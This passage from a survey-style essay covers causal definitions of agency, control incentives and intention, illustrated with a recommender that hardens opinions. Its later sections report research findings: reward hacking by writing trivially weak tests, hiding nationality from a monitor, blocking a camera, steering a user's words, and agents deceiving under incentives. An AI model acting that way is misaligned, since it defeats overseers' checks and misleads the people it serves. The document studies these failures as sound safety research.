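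But if the script's author had known that customers read their messages in the evening, she would have written a script that posted in the evening. The script and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, so on this definition they are an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat machine learning the same way. After reinforcement learning, a system's policy is usually frozen and won't respond if its actions start to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so they count the process as an agent but generally not the policy.

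Suppose the shop employs an assistant to post the offers. If he earns a commission on sales and learns about the customers' new habits, he will move the posts to the evening. He then passes the test without any help from the process that created him. If he gets a fixed fee for each post, he may not care about sales and may not change the time. But he probably would if the shop started paying only for evening posts. He is still an agent, but his utility is his pay, and we can only detect this with the test if the model includes his pay.

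The experiment can distinguish the assistant from the script only if he knows about the change. If nobody tells him, he will go on posting at eight, just as the script does. The recommender's user was in this position before he found out what the platform was doing.

The test also doesn't depend on whether the intermediary is a person or a program. A program that tried different hours and kept the ones with the best sales would adapt by itself. Such programs are often called bandit algorithms, and Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies a simple one as an agent. So if an AI model writes a fixed script for the shop, only the model and the script together could pass the test. If it writes a bandit algorithm, it creates an agent that can keep adapting to customers after the model stops running.

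Whether the fixed script counts as part of an agent therefore depends on whether we include its creation process. Kenton and colleagues think that including it is often right when we are looking for goal-directed behaviour, since simple systems get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. They also use adaptation to separate the effects an agent is trying to have from incidental ones. Suppose the morning post also wakes some customers by making their phones buzz. Waking them was incidental if the author would have written the same script anyway, but if she chose the hour partly because it woke them, she was trying to wake them through the script.

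However, the author could only adapt the script to what she knew when she wrote it. If customers' habits change a year after she leaves, neither she nor the script will respond. She steered sales through the script under the conditions she expected, but it is much less clear that she still does after they change. Including the creation process connects the tool to its maker's aims, but those aims may be years out of date.

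It is also unclear where the creation process ends. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, commented on the post in which Kenton and colleagues presented their work, asking whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Tom Everitt, one of Kenton's co-authors, replied that evolution would have given humans a different reflex if their surroundings had been different, and he attributed the reflex to "an agentic decision by evolution". He gave the same answer about the ant. By this standard, many things are parts of agents. Everitt then suggested a narrower class of "proper agents", which are agentic in themselves and don't merely inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify because we can adapt to a new environment without evolving again. He called these thoughts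 half-developed, but we need some distinction like this if we want to say that the assistant is a second agent and the script is not.

### One agent or two

Even if the test correctly finds that an intermediary adapts, it can miscount the agents. The procedure assigns decisions to agents according to the utilities they serve, so it cannot distinguish two agents with the same utility. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a robot that helps a human and has to infer her preferences from what she does. Both have the same utility, so the procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a mistake and hope to correct it.

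In the same way, a perfectly loyal assistant would become part of his employer. People say something close to this when they call a trusted deputy someone's right hand, but it would be a bad basis for deciding who did what, because the deputy still makes his own decisions and may know things his employer doesn't.

The number of agents in a system can also depend on how detailed the model of it is. Kenton and colleagues discuss a common design in reinforcement learning with two parts, an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses the action that the critic rates highest. In a detailed model, these are two agents. The critic's utility depends on how accurate its estimates are, and the actor's depends on following the critic's advice. If we change how actions affect the world, the critic changes its estimates, and the actor responds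 only to the new estimates. In a coarser model, which leaves out the critic's advice, there is one agent choosing actions to get reward. Kenton and colleagues consider both models accurate.

An employee who follows his adviser's recommendations exactly is in the actor's position. He adapts to what the adviser says, not to the effects of his own actions. In the detailed model he is an agent whose goal is to comply, and in the coarser one he and the adviser are one agent. In a reply to a comment on their post, Zachary Kenton said he expects that a coarser model will usually preserve the presence of some agency in the system, but not the number of agents or which variables are the decisions, though he said he had no results on this.

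The procedure can also miss an agent altogether. Suppose a shopkeeper decides at the end of the year whether to pay her assistant a bonus. By then he has done his work, so paying the bonus cannot increase this year's sales. But if she is known to reward hard work, he will have worked harder, so her policy affects her profits even though her decision doesn't. Kenton and colleagues show that in cases with this structure, their procedure labels a decision like the shopkeeper's as an ordinary chance variable, because no path leads from it to the agent's own utility. If the assistant could see the bonus before he started work, such a path would exist. Causal games, which model several agents at once, reuse mechanism variables to represent how agents respond to one another's policies.

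This failure matters most here, because influencing someone through their expectations is one of the main ways to act through them. An experimenter who relied on the procedure would find the assistant but miss the person the assistant was working for.

### What the test cannot settle

We can test a program by running it in many simulated environments, but we can't do this with most people. To find out whether Smith shot Clifford because of what shooting would achieve, we would have to change what shooting achieves, tell Smith about the change and see whether he still fires. Nobody will run that experiment, so we have to guess the result from what we know about Smith.

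A critical comment on Kenton and colleagues' post goes further, arguing that a mechanism is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination and can be anything" if we can't intervene on it and only ever observe it through the variable it governs. The commenter suggests that mechanism variables often represent somebody's beliefs about how things work, and that we should draw the arrows accordingly.

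This seems too strong. We routinely and correctly predict what people would do if their circumstances changed, often because we have seen how they and others behaved in similar situations. But the comment is right that such evidence is indirect. Everitt, answering a question about computing costs, said that the method was never meant to list all the agents in an environment, which is not yet possible. He thinks it is enough that the experiment could be run in principle, because this makes clear what we are claiming when we call something an agent. If so, the test helps us state a disagreement about Smith precisely but may not help us resolve it.

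Carey doubted even that there is always a right answer. To apply the test to a physical system, we have to decide which parts of it count as the policy, and which of the policy's causes represent the agent's influence on the world. He thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. Everitt replied that if a situation repeats, we can derive the division between ordinary and mechanism variables. For example, a bandit algorithm's choice in one round depends on its earlier choices and rewards. If we combine the rounds into one, its policy becomes a mechanism that responds to how rewards work.

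This is harder to do with people because, as the same critical comment points out, agents capable of reflection, such as humans, can change how they make a certain kind of decision after a single experience. For example, an assistant who receives one suspicious instruction may start checking all of them. An ordinary event would then have changed his policy, whereas the test assumes that policies stay fixed within each round.

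The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint, the thermometer built from it, and whether the thermometer's readings are correct. When the model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the readings is its utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes a decision. If it omits only the correctness of the readings, the blueprint is still a decision, but its utility is the thermometer. They don't regard these results as contradictory. In the model without the blueprint, for example, the thermometer variable also represents the choice to produce that kind of thermometer.

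The same thing can happen to the shop's script. Suppose we leave its author out of the model and ask whether the script would have posted at a different hour if customers had already preferred the evening when she wrote it. It would have, so the hour counts as a decision under the test. A modeller who has forgotten the author could easily conclude that the script is an agent in its own right.

The definition also has to cover systems that adapt to some changes and not to others. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, treat adaptation as a matter of degree and distinguish its speed, its effectiveness, its robustness (how many kinds of change the agent can cope with) and its retargetability (whether it can take on new goals). The shop's assistant might move the posts to the evening within a week and recover most of the lost sales. He might still fail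 to notice that half the customers had switched to a different platform, or be unable to adjust when the shop's goal changed from maximising sales to clearing old stock. A yes-or-no test would have to be based on one of these changes and ignore the rest. Timescale matters too. MacDermott and colleagues observe that a person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to grow warmer fur.

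Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on Kenton and colleagues' definition. Their "functional agency" requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, to represent how its actions relate to outcomes, and to adapt when that relationship changes. The system can be given its objective by someone else, so functional agency is about choosing means and not ends. Each requirement comes in grades:

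| System | How it represents outcomes | How it adapts |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | It doesn't | It doesn't |
| Autonomous car | Models the effects of steering and braking | Adjusts to conditions on the road |
| Robotic gripper | Models the effects of its grip | Updates its policy after success or failure |
| Language model | Correlations between prompts and responses | Uses the context of the conversation |
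| Human | Imagines alternatives to what happened | Reflects, and can change strategy altogether |

Miehling and colleagues assign these grades by argument, without running the causal test on the systems, and they describe language models as of early 2025. The grades also depend on the scale. In their table, a language model gets the lowest grade of adaptation above none, because it uses the context of the conversation without changing its internal parameters. MacDermott and colleagues use a scale from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, which ranks agents by whether they adapt through evolution, experience, planning or learning from others. They place language models on the highest level, partly because a user can teach them things in a prompt, which relies on the same ability to use context.

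### Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

Kenton and colleagues call a choice of variables a frame, and say that what counts as a decision or a utility depends on it. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that agency itself also depends on a frame. They start from four conditions common in philosophical accounts. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself does not determine.

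The agent's boundary is the easiest case. In an example borrowed from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick. Depending on what the person is doing, we might count the stick as part of how he acts and observes, or as one more object. For the source of action, the argument relies on Kenton and colleagues' point about the choice of variables.

Goals are difficult to attribute to a system because we can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. In reinforcement learning, a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour, since no other behaviour would have earned more. We need a further principle to decide which goals are meaningful, and Abel and colleagues say the choice of principle is arbitrary.

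Their argument about adaptation also applies to tools. Suppose the shop's script posts at eight on weekdays and at ten on Sundays. In one sense it adapts, because it responds to the day of the week, but it also follows a rule that always gives the same output for the same input. Whether it is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we decide to count. We could say the same about an employee who follows a detailed rulebook.

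Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and say that they have not defined frames rigorously or proved their claim. The examples show that we have several options, but not that the choice between them is arbitrary, because some are clearly worse than others. The broken thermostat goes on doing the same thing when we change what its setting does to the room, which is a good reason not to credit it with a goal. Abel and colleagues note that behaviour underdetermines reward *without intervention*, and the causal test is a way of intervening.

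The thermometer example also supports them less than it might seem to. Changing the variables changed which one was the decision, but all three models contained a decision. A footnote by MacDermott and colleagues gives a clearer case of agency disappearing. If Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden. We would conclude that the model was too small, not that Mr Jones had stopped being an agent.

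*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues against treating agency as frame-dependent, because doing so makes it a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. The paper instead proposes sorting systems into three ordered classes by how they process information, with genuine agency arising only in the highest class.

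The objection confuses being relative to a frame with being a matter of opinion. A passenger's speed is zero relative to her train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the ground, and both figures are objective. Similarly, once we have chosen the variables and decided whether to include the creation process, the result of the causal test depends on the system and not on us. But the comparison also exposes a weakness in Abel and colleagues' position. Physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but nobody can yet do the same for agency because "frame" has no formal definition there. Two people who start from different frames may therefore have no way to reconcile their answers.

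Goals may depend on the observer more than boundaries do. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) represents a goal as a set of "good" states that a system stays within. We can test how the system moves between states, but according to the paper, the observer decides which states are good. A different observer might attribute different norms and beliefs to the same system. We can ask a hired assistant what he wants and compare his answer with how he adapts, but a script gives us much less evidence of its goals.

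Formal definitions don't always determine which side of an interaction is the agent. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent as a function that maps the history of an interaction to an action, possibly at random, and an environment as a function that maps the history to an observation. If we swap the actions and observations, every agent becomes an environment and vice versa. In a conversation, then, the user and the chatbot are each other's environment. To say that one is acting through the other, we need something these definitions leave out, such as which of them is adapting to get a result from the other.

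People who classify AI systems still have to decide whether the humans an agent works through are part of the agent or part of its environment. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) places them in the environment. Its category of "mediated environments" covers cases in which an AI agent can influence the outside world only through human intermediaries. This is a reasonable choice for grading how much an AI system can affect, but it would be a poor one for a hospital that relies on its nurses to catch a chatbot's mistakes, because the hospital needs to know whether a nurse would act differently if the recommended dose were dangerous.

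## When a system has an incentive to influence the people between it and its goal

Before switching on a recommender, a platform would want to know whether the system gains from hardening people's opinions. In the earlier example, the polarising post raised the chance of a click from 0.5 to 0.7, and it did so only by changing the user's opinion. Everitt and colleagues give definitions that let a designer detect this kind of gain from the causal model alone, without running the system.

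### Value of control and control incentives

A variable has positive value of control if the agent could do better by setting it directly. To test for this, we let the agent choose the variable's equation, g, as well as its own policy, and ask whether the highest expected utility it can reach goes up:

```
max over policies E[U]  <  max over policies and g E[U_g]
```

By choosing only which post to show, the recommender can achieve a click probability of at most 0.7. If it could also set the user's opinion, it would do best to make the opinion strong and show the neutral post, which the user would click with probability 0.8. The opinion therefore has a positive value of control, equal to the difference of 0.1.

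This definition ignores whether the agent can affect the variable. Everitt and colleagues draw a fuller diagram of the recommender, which includes the user's opinions before he saw any posts. Those opinions can also have value of control, because different ones might have led to more clicks, but no post can change what he used to think.

An instrumental control incentive adds the missing condition. An agent has such an incentive on a variable X if there is some decision d for which, under every optimal policy,

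```
E[U_{X_d} | what the agent observes]  ≠  E[U | what the agent observes]
```

The right-hand side is the utility the agent expects from acting optimally. The left-hand side is the utility it expects if it still acts optimally but X takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen d. This is a nested counterfactual because we first work out what X would have been under d, then use that value in a world where the agent makes a different decision.

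In the recommender example, the optimal choice is the polarising post, which the user clicks with probability 0.7. If we keep that post on the screen but give him the mild opinion he would have had after seeing the neutral post, the probability becomes 0.4. Because the probability changes, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on his opinion. For the user who discounts polarising posts, the probability is 0.5 in both cases, so the recommender has no such incentive.

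An agent can have a control incentive on a variable that has no value of control. Suppose again that a user with a strong opinion clicks a polarising post with probability 0.9. The recommender gets 0.9 from the post, and being able to set the opinion directly would add nothing, because the opinion is already the one that produces the most clicks. The recommender still has a control incentive on the opinion, because keeping it mild would cut the click rate from 0.9 to 0.4.

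### What a diagram can rule out

Designers often know which variables affect which others long before they know any probabilities, and this is enough to check whether an instrumental control incentive is possible. Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal influence diagram with one decision allows such an incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility. In the recommender's diagram, the path from post to opinion to click meets this condition, so the diagram allows an incentive to influence opinion.

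The criterion is sound, meaning that without such a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If no path leads from the decision to X, X would have had the same value under any decision, so the substitution changes nothing. If no path leads from X to a utility, the substitution changes X but not the utility. Either way, the two sides of the inequality are equal.

The test is also complete: whenever the path exists, at least one model with that diagram has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues show this by building a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it and every other variable is zero. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and its utility equals its choice, so it chooses 1. Setting X to the value it would have had if the agent had chosen 0 lowers the utility from 1 to 0. A stricter test that used only the arrows would wrongly find no incentive in this model.

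If the diagram is right, a missing path guarantees that the incentive is absent, but a path shows only that the incentive is possible. For example, a diagram with an arrow from post to opinion has the same path for the ordinary user and for the one who discounts polarising posts, although only the ordinary user gives the recommender an incentive.

Even when we have the numbers to show that an incentive exists, we don't know how much it matters. A fall from 0.7 to 0.699 would satisfy the definition, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria can't compare the strength of incentives. The definition also concerns optimal policies, while a real system may never have discovered the behaviour that would increase its utility. Finally, the definition leaves out side effects. If strong opinions make the user quarrel with his brother, and no utility depends on the brother, then by this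 definition the recommender has no incentive to cause the quarrel, even if every optimal policy causes it.

The theorem allows only one decision, so it can't treat the user's choices as decisions alongside the recommender's. The modeller has to assume a policy for the user instead, which represents the user's behaviour as an equation in the model. Whether the recommender has an incentive to influence the user then depends on the assumed policy.

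### From incentive to intention

Because the definition asks only whether two numbers differ, it also covers influence that costs the agent something. Suppose that people like polarising posts, but that a strong opinion makes them click slightly less on everything:

| Post | Mild opinion | Strong opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Polarising | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The polarising post is still optimal, with a click rate of 0.7 against 0.5, and it still hardens the user's opinion. Keeping his opinion mild would raise the click rate from 0.7 to 0.8, so by the definition there is a control incentive. But because the hardening lowers the click rate, it would be odd to say that this recommender shows the post in order to harden his opinion.

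Formal definitions of intention are meant to exclude such cases. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner proposed one in 2018, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues revised it in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). Roughly, under both definitions, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would have been at least as good for it, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. In the original example, a neutral post would earn 0.8 if it were guaranteed to produce a strong opinion. That is at least as good as 0.7, so the recommender intends to harden the opinion. With the numbers in the table above, a neutral post with the same guarantee would earn only 0.4, so the recommender does not intend to harden the opinion.

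In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would not light the fire if the money were coming anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car. This matches what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent also covers nearly certain side effects, so it would include destroying the car.

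Sometimes no single outcome is enough reason to act. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her tax, and would keep her money if she could have only one of these. Ward and colleagues therefore count a set of outcomes as intended together if no smaller set would have been enough. Donating also signs her up for a newsletter, but she doesn't intend this because it isn't part of any such set.

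The definition also applies when the outcome is someone else's act. Jones, who lies to Smith, intends him to shoot Clifford if keeping quiet would have suited Jones just as well had Smith been certain to shoot anyway. It doesn't matter whether Smith is a mechanism or a free agent, because Ward and colleagues base intention on the agent's own model of the world. Jones only needs to expect that the lie will work. Likewise, if a man on his way to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle, he doesn't kill him intentionally.

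Ward and colleagues object that under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, an agent can intend outcomes it cannot influence. They imagine a video recommender whose user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. Since this is the best outcome for the recommender, the older definition implies that it intends the user to watch by falling asleep, and does not intend to get him to watch by showing him something addictive. Their own definition reverses this. They prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model, which means, roughly, that the outcome would not have happened otherwise.

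They also prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as a control incentive. The two recommenders in this section have identical diagrams, and only the click rates show which one intends to harden opinions.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

A trained system's model of the world is hard to read, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition based on adaptation, which Kenton and colleagues also used to find agents. We guarantee the outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system always adapts optimally and never changes its behaviour without gaining from it.

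They apply the test to existing experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which a player collects a coin at the end of each level. When researchers placed the coin right in front of one trained agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The agent had been rewarded in training for collecting the coin, but that goal was not enough to explain its behaviour. A diagram with the coin as the agent's utility would have given the wrong prediction.

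Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in conversations where it could act only through the user. They told it to make the user say "banana". When the user suggested an apple for breakfast, GPT-4 kept hinting at a yellow fruit, but when the user mentioned a banana, it just agreed it was a good choice. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 intended the user to say the word.

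Another of their conversations shows how the test can fail. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. It is hard to guarantee an outcome in a conversation without also giving the model new information, and the model may be responding to that information instead.

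### Taking the opinion out of the objective

Penalising a recommender for hardening opinions would require someone to decide which opinions are good, and a platform may have no right to make that decision. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinion, instead of for actual clicks. No path then runs from the influenced opinion to the utility, so the incentive to influence it disappears. Because the user's original opinion was mild, the neutral post earns 0.5 and the polarising one 0.4.

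This works only if the predictions are about the original user. If the separate model learns from clicks that people made after weeks of polarising posts, the hardened opinions are already in its data. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if offered by itself.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalise this remedy in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to damage on purpose. Examples include political beliefs and the price of an asset, since deliberately moving the price may be illegal. Their agent scores each action by the utility it would bring if the delicate part developed as it would under a default action. The score therefore counts only the action's effects along causal paths that avoid the delicate part.

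For the recommender, we hold the opinion at a baseline and compare the two posts:

| Post | Actual clicks | Opinion held at mild | Opinion held at strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Polarising | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

If the neutral post is the default, the opinion stays mild and the neutral post wins 0.5 to 0.4. The platform gives up some clicks as a result.

An agent with a path-specific objective has no incentive to influence the delicate part of its environment, but it doesn't try to keep that part unchanged either. Farquhar and colleagues compare it with an ordinary agent in a small simulation where the agent fetches an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns a reward of 1. A short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push him into a river. The ordinary agent pushes him in and collects 10. The agent with the path-specific objective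 evaluates its plans as if he would still be on the path after being pushed, so pushing him gains nothing and it takes the long route.

If he falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short route. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful because the agent responds to changes without having a reason to cause them. But the agent also has no reason to pull him out, just as a system with no incentive to influence people's opinions has no incentive to protect those opinions.

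### Influence without an incentive

Removing the incentive to change opinions may not stop a system from changing them. Suppose a user with a mild opinion clicks the polarising post with probability 0.6, and the neutral one still with probability 0.5. Even if the recommender chooses posts as though his opinion will stay mild, it shows him the polarising one because he is more likely to click it, and his opinion hardens just as it did before.

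Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised a general form of this problem in 2021. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, an agent may systematically influence a delicate variable that carries information about its utility, even with no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues accept this and reply that the method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is "stable", meaning that behaviour not aimed at it is unlikely to damage it. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

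Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influences from many directions. But they admit that the posts a person finds most interesting could happen to be the ones that radicalise him. They see no straightforward way to prove stability, which they treat as an empirical matter of degree, but a designer can show that something is unstable by finding one ordinary behaviour that damages it.

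Farquhar and colleagues ran their own experiment in an unstable environment. In a simulation built by other researchers, recommenders chose among ten kinds of article for ten types of user. Users who clicked became more likely to return, and all users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replaced the least successful. Farquhar and colleagues treated the users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since they thought it fair for a platform to win loyalty through good service.

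Over 100 runs, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, but did not stop it. Even a recommender that picked articles at random caused some drift, because exposure always increases interest in this simulation. An accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. The reply to Armstrong and Gorman therefore concedes more than it rebuts. The method can keep a recommender from using someone's opinion to get more clicks, but that doesn't help a user whose opinion hardens as a side effect.

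### Who chooses the baseline

The score also depends on what we assume would have happened to the user's opinion otherwise. In the table above, the neutral post scores higher whether the baseline opinion is mild or strong. But if a user with a strong opinion clicks the polarising post with probability 0.9, the neutral post scores higher only when the baseline is mild (0.5 to 0.4). When the baseline is strong, the polarising post scores higher (0.9 to 0.8).

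Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to set the baseline, and tried all of them in the simulation:

| Baseline | General method | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed state | Keep the delicate part as it was | Users keep their initial preferences |
| State baseline | Assume a rule for how it changes | Each user's favourite topic gains slightly at every step |
| Policy baseline | Simulate a trusted default policy | Preferences develop under random recommendations |

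All three reduced the drift by similar amounts. The policy baseline, which they consider the most principled, did slightly better than the others.

Scoring recommendations by a user's original preferences works only if those preferences would have changed little anyway. If a user comes to love opera over five years for reasons unrelated to the platform, a recommender with a fixed baseline still scores posts by his original tastes. A policy baseline allows for such changes, but someone has to choose the default policy, and there may be no neutral one, since random recommendations and newspaper front pages also change what people like.

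Farquhar and colleagues leave it to the system's designers to choose the baseline and decide what counts as delicate, and describe this as a complicated ethical decision. A platform that earns money from clicks would therefore be the one judging how its users' opinions would have developed without it. The only mathematical constraint is that the baseline must not depend on the agent's own actions. If it did, the incentive would return. A baseline that follows what actually happens gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

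Data can't fully settle the choice either. Beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify path-specific effects because of the cross-world problem described earlier. Designers can compute these effects in a simulation, but they must assume that simulated people change their minds as real people do.

### An agent's own later steps as intermediaries

A recommender that runs for months also chooses the posts a user sees between today's post and next month's clicks. It may therefore get more clicks by hardening the user's opinion now and exploiting it later. To remove this kind of incentive, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed a training method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The method targets reward hacking, in which a system gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want.

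Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. An agent can then learn a long plan, but only if each step looks good to the overseer in advance.

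Farquhar and colleagues analyse MONA with the graphical criterion. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, paths run from an action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all those states and rewards. MONA excludes later rewards from the utility for the present action, so the incentive covers only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval. They point out that the agent therefore still has an incentive to manipulate the overseer, for instance by making an action look better than it is. MONA also can't help with an undesirable act that is rewarded within a single step, such as flattering a user. Our three-variable recommender is an example if the user's opinion hardens and the click occurs before the next decision.

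Two experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. In one, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and earned a reward if the code passed them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that bad code could pass them. Its measured reward was high, but its code did poorly on tests it hadn't written. Training with MONA produced better code, though the measured reward was lower.

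In the other experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality, its score fell sharply, which showed that its rewritten text still conveyed nationality. The same change hardly affected the score of the model trained with MONA.

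An accident during the research suggests that the monitor did not teach the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers mistakenly reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out of the text and conveyed it indirectly. The researchers think it was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

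In one version of the experiment, approval depended on outcomes. A frozen copy of the model made the loan decision from each rewritten application, and that decision served as the approval. The model being trained no longer had a reason to cooperate with its own later self, but it learned to write summaries that were more or less favourable depending on the applicant's nationality, which swayed the frozen copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues expect a similar problem if a human overseer finishes the task and bases approval on the result, because the agent would benefit from influencing the overseer.

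In a third experiment, an agent pushes boxes into a hole on a simple grid. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses the released data for a version with a small neural network and reports that the agent cheated this way 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. An agent trained with MONA and a perfect overseer never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

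Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with one that had learned from examples to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best of these runs, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it had learned to do very little. The absence of cheating is therefore weak evidence that an imperfect overseer is safe.

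Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for present systems, because it also prevents an agent from learning good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. They also report an experiment in which the expected incentive had no lasting effect. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each valued the prize more than the other did in half of them. They could have done better by taking turns to win at a very low price. Under ordinary training they sometimes tried this and earned more, but they always went back to competing. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to the training set-up, so the lack of lasting collusion is weak evidence about how better-trained agents would behave.

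### Does the incentive change what language models do?

When a language model does something useful for its goal, it may be acting on an incentive, or it may have done the same thing because the instructions seemed to allow it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates these explanations. The model has an official way to complete a task, and there is also a shortcut that it has to discover from logs, notes and schedules in its workspace. The prompt never tells it to take the shortcut. Two of the variants permit the shortcut, but it helps with the task in only one of them. If the model takes the shortcut more often when it helps, permission can't explain the difference. This is close to the causal definition, since the designers change whether an action leads to the goal and keep everything else the same.

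*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measured how often language-model agents deceive when they have an incentive to. The base model did so 51% of the time (95% confidence interval 44% to 58%). Some of that deception may not be due to the incentive, since a model may also deceive without one. Fine-tuning the model towards honesty, with outcomes as the reward, lowered the rate to 40% and was the only training method tested that clearly changed it. Rewards that favoured business results over honesty raised the estimate by up to 8 points, but the increase was too uncertain to count as an effect.

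Some of the training made the lies more effective without clearly making them more frequent. After fine-tuning on dialogues graded for deception, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 77% when the training favoured business results, and to 76% when it favoured honesty. This suggests that training a model to be honest can make it better at deceiving people. These figures can't be combined with the 51%, because the researchers measured success in conversations without the incentive.

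## Intermediaries who anticipate the system's behaviour

So far, the modeller has decided in advance whether the recommender's user discounts polarising posts. To explain why the user would start or stop discounting them, we have to give him a decision and a utility of his own. His best way of reading and the recommender's best choice of post then depend on each other.

### Two agents in one model

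In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) call this kind of model a causal game. It is a causal influence diagram with several agents, each with decisions and utilities.

Suppose the user can't recognise a polarising post on sight, so he has to decide in advance whether to trust or discount what he reads. Discounting takes effort, which lowers his utility by 1. A polarising post hardens his opinion only if he trusts it, and a hardened opinion lowers his utility by 5. The click probabilities below come from the original recommender example, and the utility losses are invented.

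| Post | User trusts it | User discounts it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Click 0.5, user loses 0 | Click 0.5, user loses 1 |
| Polarising | Click 0.7, user loses 5 | Click 0.4, user loses 1 |

If the user always trusts posts, the recommender does best to show polarising ones. The user would then do better to discount posts, so the recommender should switch to neutral ones, and the user can go back to trusting them.

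A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. In this game's only equilibrium, both agents choose at random. The user trusts a third of posts, so a polarising post has a click probability of 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as a neutral one. The recommender shows polarising posts a fifth of the time, so the user loses 1/5 × 5 = 1 on average by trusting, the same as by discounting. If the user's habits were fixed, the recommender could get a click rate of 0.7 by hardening his opinion. At equilibrium it gets 0.5, which it could also get by showing only neutral posts.

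Hammond and colleagues represent this mutual dependence with mechanism variables, which stand for the rules that determine other variables. An agent's decision rule has incoming arrows from whatever the agent takes into account when choosing it. The user's rule depends on his costs and on the recommender's rule, and the recommender's rule depends on the click probabilities and on the user's rule, so the arrows between the two rules form a loop. Hammond and colleagues point out that games break a common assumption in causal modelling, that the mechanisms in a system are independent and one can change without the others changing too.

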